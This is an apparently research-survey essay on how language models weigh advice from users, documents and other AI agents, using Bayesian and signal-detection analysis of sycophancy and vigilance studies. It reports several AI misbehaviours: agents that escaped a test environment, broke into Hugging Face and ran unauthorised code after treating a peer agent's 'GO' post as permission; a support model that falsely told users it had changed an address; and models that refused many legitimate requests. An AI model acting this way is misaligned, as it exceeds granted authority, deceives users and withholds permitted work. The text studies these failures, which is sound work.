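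The sales representative said in all 100 calls that the company could meet the customer's timeline, and said in 76 that the order fitted the budget. The company's price list and installation policy contradicted the representative in 31 cases. In one example, the representative promises that the order fits the budget and that installation will take a day, but the order is $1,400 over budget and installation takes three days. Balakavi counted how many of the 31 deals each of seven models approved. Kimi K2.6 approved 27 (87%), GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol approved 28 each, GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.1 approved 29 each, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max approved 30 each (97%). With only 31 cases, the differences between models mean little.

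Balakavi concludes that the models erred because the representative persuaded them, not because they lacked information, since only 3 of the 35 deals that failed on budget or timeline had no assurance. But the models saw only the transcript, not the prices or the installation policy, so they could not tell that an assurance was false. Representatives also gave assurances in nearly every call, so nearly every mistake would come with one whatever its cause.

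In Balakavi's counts, the assurance about the timeline came in every call, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The assurance about the budget came in 57 of the 77 calls where the budget was sufficient (74%) and 19 of the 23 where it wasn't (83%), a ratio of about 0.9. A vigilant listener would therefore give neither assurance any weight. But 88 of the 100 orders met the timeline and 77 met the budget. A listener who knew those rates, ignored the representative and had to give a verdict would still have approved most or all of the 31 deals, unless something else in the call, such as the size of the order, revealed the problem. The high approval rate is consistent with either a gullible model or a sceptical one that had no price list.

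To find out which it was, one would have to change the representative's assurance and keep the rest of the call the same. If a model still approved the same deals without the assurance, the assurance wasn't the cause. Balakavi acknowledges that the study didn't vary the assurance or test a prompt pointing out the representative's incentive.

Another result suggests that the assurances weren't very persuasive. When Balakavi gave Claude Sonnet 5 the catalogue along with the call and asked about each factor separately, the model found 16 of 19 budget problems and 7 of 10 timeline problems, even though the transcripts still contained the representatives' promises. The model seems to have relied on the promises mainly when it had no better evidence. That can still do harm, since a user might want to be told that the price needs checking, and the task didn't offer that answer.

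Balakavi also has a stake, and discloses it. The paper recommends having a model extract the facts and ordinary code apply the company's rules, and Balakavi's employer sells software that works this way. Balakavi predicted that a second type of task would confirm the approach, but reports that it did not. Readers have more reason to believe that admission than the headline result, because Balakavi had an incentive to leave it out.

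### Speaking against one's own interest

The rational model explains why such admissions are persuasive. Suppose the stranger who would earn a bonus for card A recommends card B instead. She would do this 8.3% of the time if B were better and 1.8% of the time if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. That is twice the ratio for a stranger without a bonus, and over four times the ratio for one who recommends the card that pays her. Her recommendation is also evidence that she is benevolent. If the listener couldn't tell whether her benevolence was 0.2 or 0.8, advice to take B would be about nine times as likely at 0.8.

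The effect depends on the speaker caring at least a little about the listener. If λ were 0, she would recommend B equally rarely whichever card was better, so a recommendation of B would be an accident or a sign of some other reward that the listener had missed. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that a statement against interest should usually, but not always, raise a speaker's credibility. Admitting a small weakness is a well-known sales technique, and the statement may not come from its supposed source.

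Loi looked at how models treat sources that depart from their expected positions. In an informal audit, a model rated the same short argument several times in one conversation, each time under a different name. The subject was often Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping the limit 0.65 out of 1, both without a name and under the name of Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Under the name of Saskia Esken, co-chair of the Social Democrats, the rating fell to 0.60, and the model explained that the position didn't fit her party's usual stance. But in another conversation, the model raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 under Lindner's name, on the grounds that only serious economic pressure would have changed his mind.

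A surprising position counts as grounds for suspicion in the first response and as evidence in the second. The model gave no rule for choosing between them. In eight of the 26 runs the ratings never changed, so neither response was dependable. Each run was also a single conversation, so earlier ratings could influence later ones.

Loi's preregistered follow-up study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator, each in a separate request. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about American AI policy at 0.359 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument on the same subject at 0.742 from CODEPINK and 0.721 from College Republicans. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings, so the model must have been responding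 to the combination of source and argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed similar effects on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o showed little effect on any pair.

These results suggest, but don't quite establish, that models penalize sources for speaking against their own interest. The study never presented the arguments without a named source, so GPT-6 Sol may have marked College Republicans up for an expected position rather than marking CODEPINK down for an unexpected one. An unexpected position also doesn't necessarily go against the source's interest. And the models were rating the strength of arguments they could read in full, for which the source should matter much less than it does for a claim taken on trust.

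A model can reasonably withhold the extra credit for a recommendation against the sender's interest if it suspects that the message carries the wrong name. In the earlier example, the stranger with a bonus for card A rarely recommends B. If 5% of messages carry the wrong name and recommend either card at random, a message under her name that recommends B has a 34% chance of being misattributed. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4.6 to about 2.5, not much more than for a stranger without a bonus.

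A model has less reason to rate an argument lower than it would without any name, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with Esken. If the label is wrong, the source is unknown, just as it is for an unsigned argument. The lower rating would make sense only if people tend to put false names on bad arguments. Loi says such ratings come from confusing three separate questions: whether the source really made the argument, how far to trust the source, and how good the argument is.

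### Motives that the model has to infer

When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B knew who was giving advice and what she would earn, they discounted the advice in roughly the same cases as people did. So a lack of ability can't explain why motives mattered so little when the same three models rated adverts. More likely, they failed to use that ability when nobody had spelled out the motive. In support of this explanation, a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation for every combination of model and prompt. But no correlation rose above 0.312, so either the reminder was too weak or much of the gap came from differences between the products.

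DeepSeek-R1's results show that stating a speaker's motive isn't always enough to make a model weigh the advice sensibly. Given the same speakers and incentives, it weighed them sensibly when the advice was for itself but not when it was for someone else. An assistant usually reads recommendations on someone else's behalf, so the model failed in the more common role.

The case is less clear for the models of 2026. In Balakavi's sales calls, the representative's incentive is unstated, and Loi's sources have political positions but no known payment. Neither study includes a version where the motive is stated, so a model that fails may be unable to reason about motives, or able to but not doing it. Sales calls could separate these explanations if the representative's pay varied between a commission, a fixed salary, and a bonus that depended on the customer still being satisfied a year later.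 A model that can reason about motives should trust the representative on commission least and the one with the bonus most. If a model did this when the transcript included the terms of pay, but trusted a representative whose terms were unstated as much as a salaried one, it would be able to reason about motives but not be doing so when the terms were missing.

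## When the source is another AI agent

Another AI agent can have a hidden motive because it may work for a different principal (the person or firm an agent acts for). A seller's agent, for example, bargains with a shopping agent on behalf of someone who wants a higher price. Its instructions can bias its advice just as a bonus would bias a salesperson's, and the shopping agent usually can't see those instructions.

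A language model can also write a fluent case for either side of a question in seconds, whereas a person has to work to defend a false claim in detail. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, used this ability to create deceptive peers. They had a model justify the right answer, then had the same model introduce small errors that led to a different answer. The fluency of such an argument is no evidence that its conclusion is true, so the reader has to check the steps.

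### Shared errors

Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models, even those from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on a right answer that the key marked wrong.

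*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If an event that sensible forecasters thought likely doesn't happen, they will all have overestimated its probability, even if they worked independently.

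Shared errors make agreement less informative. Suppose a listener and a peer are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, the peer will agree with the listener 80% of the time when the listener is right and 6.7% of the time when the listener is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 12. Suppose instead that the peer is still right on 80% of questions overall but fails on half of those the listener gets wrong, and that 60% of the time when both are wrong, they give the same answer. The peer will then agree 87.5% of the time when the listener is right and 30% when the listener is wrong, so the ratio falls to 2.9.

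Disagreement remains informative even when two models tend to make the same errors. If they are equally accurate and give different answers, each is equally likely to be right. A model should therefore be wary when a similar model confirms its answer, but it has no reason to dismiss one that contradicts it. If several similar models contradict it, however, the later ones add little evidence to the first.

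### The same claim from different sources

Few experiments attribute the same claim to a user, a document and an AI agent in turn, but two recent studies each cover part of the comparison.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an expert or reference work. They were particularly likely to follow the output of a lookup tool, and most were nearly as likely to follow a user who reported that output.

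Another agent's report can also reach a model as the output of a tool call. The model might then trust the report as much as it would a lookup, even if the agent was guessing.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, that a group of friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If nine sources gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with it 36.5% of the time when the sources were experts and 16.0% when they were language models. Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong, so the nine language models raised the error rate by only about five percentage points.

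The experts differed from the AI peers in being human and in having stated expertise. Friends had about the same effect as language models, so expertise probably mattered more than being human. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their answers to the reading questions. When they did, they sided with the human over the language model 91% of the time if the human was an expert and 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

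### Majorities and group labels

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that models preferred AI sources when neither side claimed expertise. They showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers and varied how the prompt described the group each participant belonged to. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows the rates with labels.

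| Groups in the prompt | Wrong answer from the model's own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

A model could have a reason to follow its own family. Seven related models show what that family usually answers, so a model that disagrees with them may have made a mistake. The researchers assigned the colours arbitrarily, so colour gives a model no such reason, yet it produced the largest gap.

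A correct dissenter sometimes made models more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Averaged over the three kinds of group, models adopted a wrong answer from their own group 16.7% of the time when the group was unanimous, and 21.4% of the time when a member of the other group gave the right answer. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment on people, by contrast, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

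These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. The rate without group labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the remaining difference between groups was small. The group labels therefore matter most in systems that save money by using models without reasoning. However, reasoning may also make models less likely to accept a correct consensus, according to work by Qu and colleagues (2026) that Soffer and colleagues cite.

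### When every peer is wrong

Training can make a model much more dependent on its peers. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions with help from two peers. One peer was right in all five earlier rounds and in the current one, while the other was always wrong. The training rewarded only a correct final answer. In a later test called All Wrong, both peers answered the current question incorrectly.

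The table shows the trained models' accuracy when the peers gave only their answers and when they also showed their reasoning.

| Model and task | Answers only, one peer right | Answers only, both wrong | With reasoning, one peer right | With reasoning, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | 73.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | 43.2% | 13.5% | 86.5% | 32.4% |
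| Qwen 2.5-3B, code | 75.7% | 12.2% | 86.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, code | 59.5% | 5.4% | 83.8% | 20.3% |

Before any training, Qwen could solve 51.4% of the mathematics problems alone, so with two wrong peers it must have failed on many problems it was able to solve. But the test was small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 37 mathematics problems, in which case 5.4% would be two right answers.

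The training setup explains much of the collapse. One of the two peers was always right, so the models could earn the full reward by choosing the better answer and never had to reject both. They also learned little about whom to trust. When the researchers reversed the peers' roles at test time, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 73.0% to 62.2%, so it must have been judging mainly the answers rather than who gave them. Like o3 in the SMeL Test, it could often pick the better of two sources but had no minimum standard for accepting either.

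When both peers were wrong, the models did better in all four cases if they could see the peers' reasoning, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to spot than a wrong final answer.

The experiment shows that rewarding right answers can teach a small model to depend on its peers, at least when one of them is always right. It doesn't show that a frontier model would copy two wrong peers. Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models, without extra training, on 40 difficult science questions with one correct peer and three deceptive ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0% alone, with the peers' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning. GPT-5-mini scored 82.5% alone, 87.5% with the answers, and 75.0% with both. The deceptive arguments may have misled GPT-5-mini, but its last two scores differ by only five questions. This test was also easier than All Wrong, because one peer always had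 the right answer.

### How agents are connected

When agents read one another's messages, a mistake can spread from one to the next. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, connected seven agents in different ways and asked them to judge 448 claims checked by the website Snopes. They used older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) so that the claims would be newer than the training data. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' reports and gave a verdict y (1 for "false", 0 for "true") with a confidence p. A formula then combined the verdicts:

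score = (α p y + (1 − α) Σ p_j y_j) / (α p + (1 − α) Σ p_j)

The sums run over the agent's neighbours, and α sets the weight of the agent's own verdict. A score of 0.5 or more counts as "false".

The best results usually came with α = 0.75, which Han and colleagues call self-reliant, but how much an agent relies on itself at that setting depends on how many neighbours it has. If all agents are equally confident, an agent with two neighbours has 60% of the weight, so they can't outvote it. With six neighbours it has only a third, and five who disagree will overrule it.

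At this setting, groups of GPT-4o agents were right 79% of the time with two neighbours each and 85% with six, compared with 70% for a single GPT-4o. They also agreed sooner with six neighbours, after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. However, the more connected groups reached more wrong verdicts with high confidence. The standard errors were as high as 0.09, so the six-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

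The formula may not be the only way the agents influenced each other. With α = 1 it gives the neighbours no weight, yet GPT-4o groups with six neighbours took only 2.9 rounds on average to agree. The agents probably changed their verdicts because they read each other's messages, although the average could be too low because it excludes groups that never agreed.

The researchers also tested networks in which a central agent made the final decision. A central GPT-4o agreed with 88% of the verdicts from other GPT-4o agents and 76% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards agents running the same model. But two copies of GPT-4o would often agree without reading each other's reports, because they have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes. To tell whether the reports influenced the central agent, a tester would need its verdict before and after it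 read them.

Models may still prefer text written by other models. *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, a 2024 paper, found that models favoured machine-written text over retrieved text. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues that found a preference for messages written by language models. One possible reason is that a passage generated for a question can address it directly. Such relevance also made web pages persuasive in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

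### Helpful and malicious advisers

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to an adviser whose aim is undisclosed. The adviser, GPT-5, had the best solution to each task and instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

In four browsing tasks, the agent had to find a safe video game download among copies of real websites, some of which carried viruses. In ten shopping tasks, it had to choose the best of four listings, one of which was a scam. In ten coding tasks, it had to choose the one of four proposed changes that fixed a security flaw without adding another. The table shows average success rates, with each kind of task counting equally.

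| Agent | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 83.3% |

Malicious advice lowered average success the most in browsing, from 79% to 29%, and in shopping, from 68% to 22%. In coding, average success fell from 67% to 41%. The agents couldn't run the code, but they could read it, which may have given them more to check than a seller's description did.

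Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at a task and vigilance are largely separate, because success without an adviser did not correlate significantly with success under malicious advice (r = 0.28). This is weak evidence, since it comes from only 18 combinations of model and task type, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7. Claude Opus 4.8's results illustrate the claim better. Without an adviser, it succeeded in 75% of browsing tasks and 70% of coding tasks. Malicious advice cut these rates to 0% and 60%, though there were only four browsing tasks.

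The agents could usually tell good advice from bad when asked to rate it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the malicious adviser's suggestions an average of −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues used such ratings to build a remedy they call a vigilance harness.

Whether the agents listened too much depends on how common malicious advisers are. Averaged over all models, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time without an adviser, 30.6% with a malicious one and 91.1% with a helpful one. At these rates, listening is better than ignoring all advice if more than about two thirds of advisers are helpful. That may be true within a company's own system, but it is less certain on a channel where any agent can post.

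Robinson and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had turned a software package manager into a message board. One agent had reasoned that its task did not permit harm to real infrastructure outside the test. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the post as proof of permission, concluded that "the GO authorization arrived" and ran unauthorised code.

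## Scoring vigilance without rewarding stubbornness

If a tester shows a model only false claims and counts how often it adopts them, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. MediPhi also got a perfect score on medical misinformation, by refusing to answer almost everything.

Research on people ran into the same problem. In the Bad News game, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves, and several studies found that they trusted false headlines less afterwards. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated one of these studies with more true tweets. Playing the game lowered belief in the true tweets as much as in the false ones, or nearly as much. The players became more suspicious without clearly getting better at telling true from false.

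### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It assumes that a model has some degree of conviction that the source is right, and adopts the source's answer when that conviction passes a threshold. Conviction varies from case to case along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve has the same shape whether the source is right or wrong, but its average is higher by d′ when the source is right. If we measure conviction from the midpoint between the two averages and call the threshold c, the rates of adopting true corrections (H, for hits) and false ones (F, for false alarms) are

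H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Its inverse, z, turns a rate back into a position on the curve, so z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives discrimination, and adding them gives bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A positive c means the model is reluctant to adopt corrections, and a negative c means it adopts them readily. The table applies the formulas to three hypothetical models, using z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.95) = 1.64.

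| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ready | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Reluctant | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +1.24 |

The reluctant and ready models both have a d′ of 0.80, so they are equally poor at telling true corrections from false ones. Given a random pair of one true and one false correction, either model would rate the true one as more convincing just over 70% of the time, compared with 88% for the balanced model. A tester who looked only at false corrections would still rank the reluctant model first and the ready one last.

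Subtracting F from H is simpler and also gives the ready and reluctant models the same score, 15 points. However, an unbiased model with the same d′ would adopt 66% of true corrections and 34% of false ones, a difference of 31 points. The simple difference therefore understates how well a biased model discriminates. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, make a similar criticism of studies that compare people's average ratings of true and false headlines.

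A model that rejects everything has an H and F of 0, where z is infinite. Researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. With 150 true and 150 false corrections, such a model then gets a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2.7, which correctly show that it doesn't distinguish true corrections from false ones and is strongly biased toward rejection.

### How much bias a model should have

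A threshold of 0 is best only if the source is right in half of all disagreements and both kinds of error cost the same. At a conviction of x, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′x), so Bayes' theorem puts the best threshold at

c = ln(odds that the source is wrong) / d′

If a search agent is right in 90% of its disagreements with a model whose d′ is 1.68, the model's best threshold c is about −1.3. At that threshold, the model would adopt 98% of true corrections and 68% of false ones, and would end up with the right answer 92% of the time, compared with 80% at a threshold of 0. Adopting most false claims can therefore be sensible when they are rare. A high d′ is always an advantage, but the best c depends on where a developer uses the model.

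*Wavering Oracles* (2026), a study of how models revise scientific answers, found examples of all three profiles. SmolLM3-3B accepted suggestions whether or not they were correct, GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct ones, and Qwen3-4B came closer to accepting only the correct ones. The study proposes using a resistant model as a critic, a receptive one to make repairs, and a selector to decide which model's contribution to use. The selector would need to be good at telling correct contributions from incorrect ones, because neither of the other two models provides that ability.

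### Seven models challenged when right and when wrong

Basta and colleagues applied signal detection to seven models, using up to 150 stable right answers and up to 150 stable wrong answers from each. Simulated users challenged both sets in the same words. Some only disagreed, in terms ranging from "I disagree with that" to "That answer is simply unacceptable". Others claimed expertise, cited a textbook, or repeated the answer. None of them gave a reason. Most conversations allowed three challenges of increasing strength, but users who repeated the answer had five.

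The table shows results for plain disagreement and for citations. Plain disagreement includes conversations in which the user also gave an identity, such as student or manager.

| Model | F, plain | H, plain | d′, plain | c, plain | F, citation | H, citation | d′, citation | c, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
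| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 83.9% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 80.7% | 90.5% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 89.6% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74.0% | 85.9% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | – | – | 96.0% | 98.0% | – | – |

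Across all four kinds of pressure, the two GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama adopted at least 96% of both right and wrong corrections. When rates are this close to 100%, a handful of conversations can change d′ a great deal, so Basta and colleagues treat Llama's scores as uninterpretable. Llama changed only 4% of its right answers when the user asked it to double-check without proposing a different answer, which suggests it wasn't simply erratic.

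H alone would have been as misleading as F alone. Under plain disagreement, Llama corrected nearly all its errors while GPT-6 Luna Pro corrected fewer than half, but Llama also gave up nearly all its right answers.

GPT-6 Luna Pro's results show why the two scores need separating. When the user repeated the answer up to five times instead of just disagreeing, the model's adoption of false corrections rose from 2.8% to 21.3%, and its adoption of true ones rose from 39.5% to 82.8%. Its d′ hardly changed (from 1.63 to 1.72), while c fell from 1.08 to −0.07, so looking only at false corrections would make this shift in c look like a collapse in vigilance. If half the corrections had been true, the model would have ended up right 81% of the time under repetition and 68% under plain disagreement. Repeating an answer adds no evidence for it, so the model had no good reason to accept more corrections,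 even though doing so would have improved its results.

Stronger wording had little effect on whether models adopted corrections. Basta and colleagues had four people rate how much pressure each message applied, and tested the messages in separate one-turn conversations. Only Ministral 3 14B adopted more corrections as the pressure rose. For the GPT-6 models, each extra point on the rating scale roughly halved the odds of adoption, but they adopted so few that some of the estimates behind this result were unreliable. In the longer conversations, models that gave in were most likely to do so at the first challenge.

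The researchers also asked the models whether the user's message had changed their answer, and most models usually said it had. When Ministral 3 8B had abandoned a correct answer after a user's unsupported claim, it denied this influence 30.5% of the time. The denial rates are approximate because human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the explanations, and some models misread the question.

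### Citations the model can't open

Users who gave a citation named a textbook and said, for example, that it settled the point, but they didn't report its contents, and the model couldn't look it up. Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, and the two larger Ministral models were more likely to adopt corrections when the user gave a citation than when the user simply disagreed. In the formal comparison, which left out users who gave an identity, the shifts in c were smaller than the table suggests, ranging from −0.23 for GPT-6 Luna to −0.93 for DeepSeek. Citations also reduced d′ for DeepSeek and all three Ministral models.

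DeepSeek adopted a slightly larger share of false corrections than true ones when the user cited a book. Its d′ was −0.45, but the confidence interval (−1.08 to 0.05) includes zero, so it may have been unable to tell true corrections from false ones rather than inclined to prefer the false ones.

The citations complicate these results because users who were right cited real books, such as Hull's *Options, Futures and Other Derivatives* for a business question, while users who were wrong cited invented ones, such as *Applied Valuation and Market Practice* by Calloway and Reith. A model could therefore have scored perfectly by adopting an answer only when it recognised the book. If models had done this, d′ should have been higher with citations than without them. It was lower for four models and no higher for the GPT-6 pair, so they seem to have made little use of this clue. Anyone who knows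 a textbook's title could also cite it for a false claim. That would be a harder test, and this design can't show how models would respond to it.

### Giving up an answer and breaking a rule

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies signal detection theory to models' decisions about whether to act, counting a hit when a model acts when it should and a false alarm when it acts but shouldn't. In one task, the seven models worked as support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, and a system note showed whether the user had passed verification.

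DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 3 14B and the GPT-6 models had no false alarms in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama had adopted nearly every correction to its answers, yet it distinguished verified requests from others almost perfectly. For these models, yielding on answers did not predict breaking the policy.

The support agent, though, could read the verification result and had been instructed to trust it. When the same model had to defend an answer about law or chemistry, nothing in the conversation settled who was right. The agent study therefore shows that these models can keep following a clear rule under pressure, but not that they would act well if the decision depended on a disputed fact.

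The two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 3 8B did so in only 12 of 960, so a count of violations alone would make it look nearly safe. But it refused half of all verified requests, and in another 20% it told the user that it had changed the address when it hadn't.

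### How much of the score comes from the questions

Basta and colleagues used different questions when the user was right than when the user was wrong, which affects what d′ means. A model may hold its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones, even if it gives both consistently. It would then give up wrong answers more often than right ones under pressure, without recognising that any correction was true.

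The results when the user only asked the model to double-check suggest that this happened. DeepSeek changed 12.4% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.57, higher than its d′ under any kind of pressure. Across the seven models, d′ in this condition ranged from 0.53 to 1.57, although nobody had proposed an answer to evaluate. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise finds that models gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, and suggests that they lacked confidence in those answers.

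By Bayes' theorem, a model should yield more readily when it is unsure, so this part of d′ isn't spurious. But it reflects what the model knows about its own answer, not how well it judges the correction. The GPT-6 models had d′ values of 0.69 and 0.86 when asked to double-check and at least 1.5 under pressure, so they probably benefited from considering the user's answer. Hearing a proposed answer seems to have made discrimination worse for DeepSeek and Ministral 3 8B. These comparisons are rough because models rarely changed their answers when only asked to check.

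Studies of the Bad News game show how much unmatched items can affect results. In an earlier study of about 1,000 participants in India, the game appeared to improve discrimination moderately (d = 0.45), but everyone rated the two sets of headlines in the same order, one before playing and one afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues reversed the order for half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant improvement. The earlier study's second set may have been easier, though the two studies also recruited people differently.

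A tester could avoid the problem by using only questions that the model gets wrong. In one conversation the user would argue for the right answer, and in another for a different wrong answer. The model's confidence in its own answer would be the same in both, so if it adopted one proposed answer more often than the other, the difference would have to come from the proposed answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar design that pairs each question with both a verified update and a plausible false one. It also recommends reporting warranted changes of answer alongside unwarranted ones.

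The formulas also assume that conviction varies by the same amount whether the source is right or wrong, an assumption Basta and colleagues did not test. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows a way to check the approach. In that study, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, after being told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This information should change a model's threshold (c) but not its ability to tell the texts apart (d′). A test of vigilance could similarly tell the model how often users are right. If d′ changed along with c, the model's behaviour would not fit the theory.

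### What other measures detect and miss

No measure in use other than d′ combines responses to true and false corrections while separating discrimination from bias. Several of the others can be used to identify things d′ can't, such as which feature of a message led the model to change its answer.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation ratio | How often a model keeps its own answer rather than the text's | Whether the text was right, and replies that give neither answer |
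| Source Preference Index | How far an estimate moves towards one source | Whether it should have moved |
| Change in answer probability when a source is named | Effects too small to change the answer | Whether the source was right |
| Swap effect | Whether a source's record affects the choice | Whether the record should have settled the case |
| Correlation with a rational model | Whether a model discounts advice in the right cases | Whether it discounts advice by the right amount |
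| Shift in log odds compared with Bayes' theorem | Whether the amount is right | Sources whose reliability nobody has stated |
| Change from success without advice | Effects of good and bad advice on actions | Whether the agent had room to improve |
| d′ and c | Discrimination and bias | Why the model adopts an answer |

The memorisation ratio that Longpre and colleagues introduced is the closest measure to a plain adoption rate. When every text is false and the model always gives one of the two answers, the ratio equals 1 − F. The ratio leaves out unsure answers, so a model that keeps its answer 10 times, adopts the text's 10 times and says it is unsure 80 times gets 50%, the same as one that keeps its answer 50 times and adopts the text's 50 times. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio also can't distinguish between questions on which the model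 never knew the answer. It proposes a susceptibility score based on how much different texts change the model's probabilities. That score is more sensitive, but it also counts texts that make the model surer of its original answer.

Pradhan and Goley's index suits numerical estimates, where a model can move part of the way toward a source's estimate. The index divides by the gap between that source's estimate and the others, so it becomes erratic when the sources nearly agree. The probability measure that Schuster and colleagues used avoids this problem and can detect a preference that never changes an answer, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

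The swap effect is better for finding causes because only the sources' records change. Zhang and colleagues sent each model 24,000 requests. Of these, 15,000 had a correct answer, including those that checked whether the model had read the records correctly.

Comparing the shift in a language model's log odds with the shift Bayes' theorem prescribes can show whether the model discounts advice by the right amount, which the correlation with a rational model used by Wu and colleagues can't. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, two models answering four-option questions moved substantially towards the option a source recommended when the source was described as right 25% of the time. That is no better than chance, so the advice should have had no effect. Both models also moved further for a source with a stated accuracy of 1% than for one at 5%.

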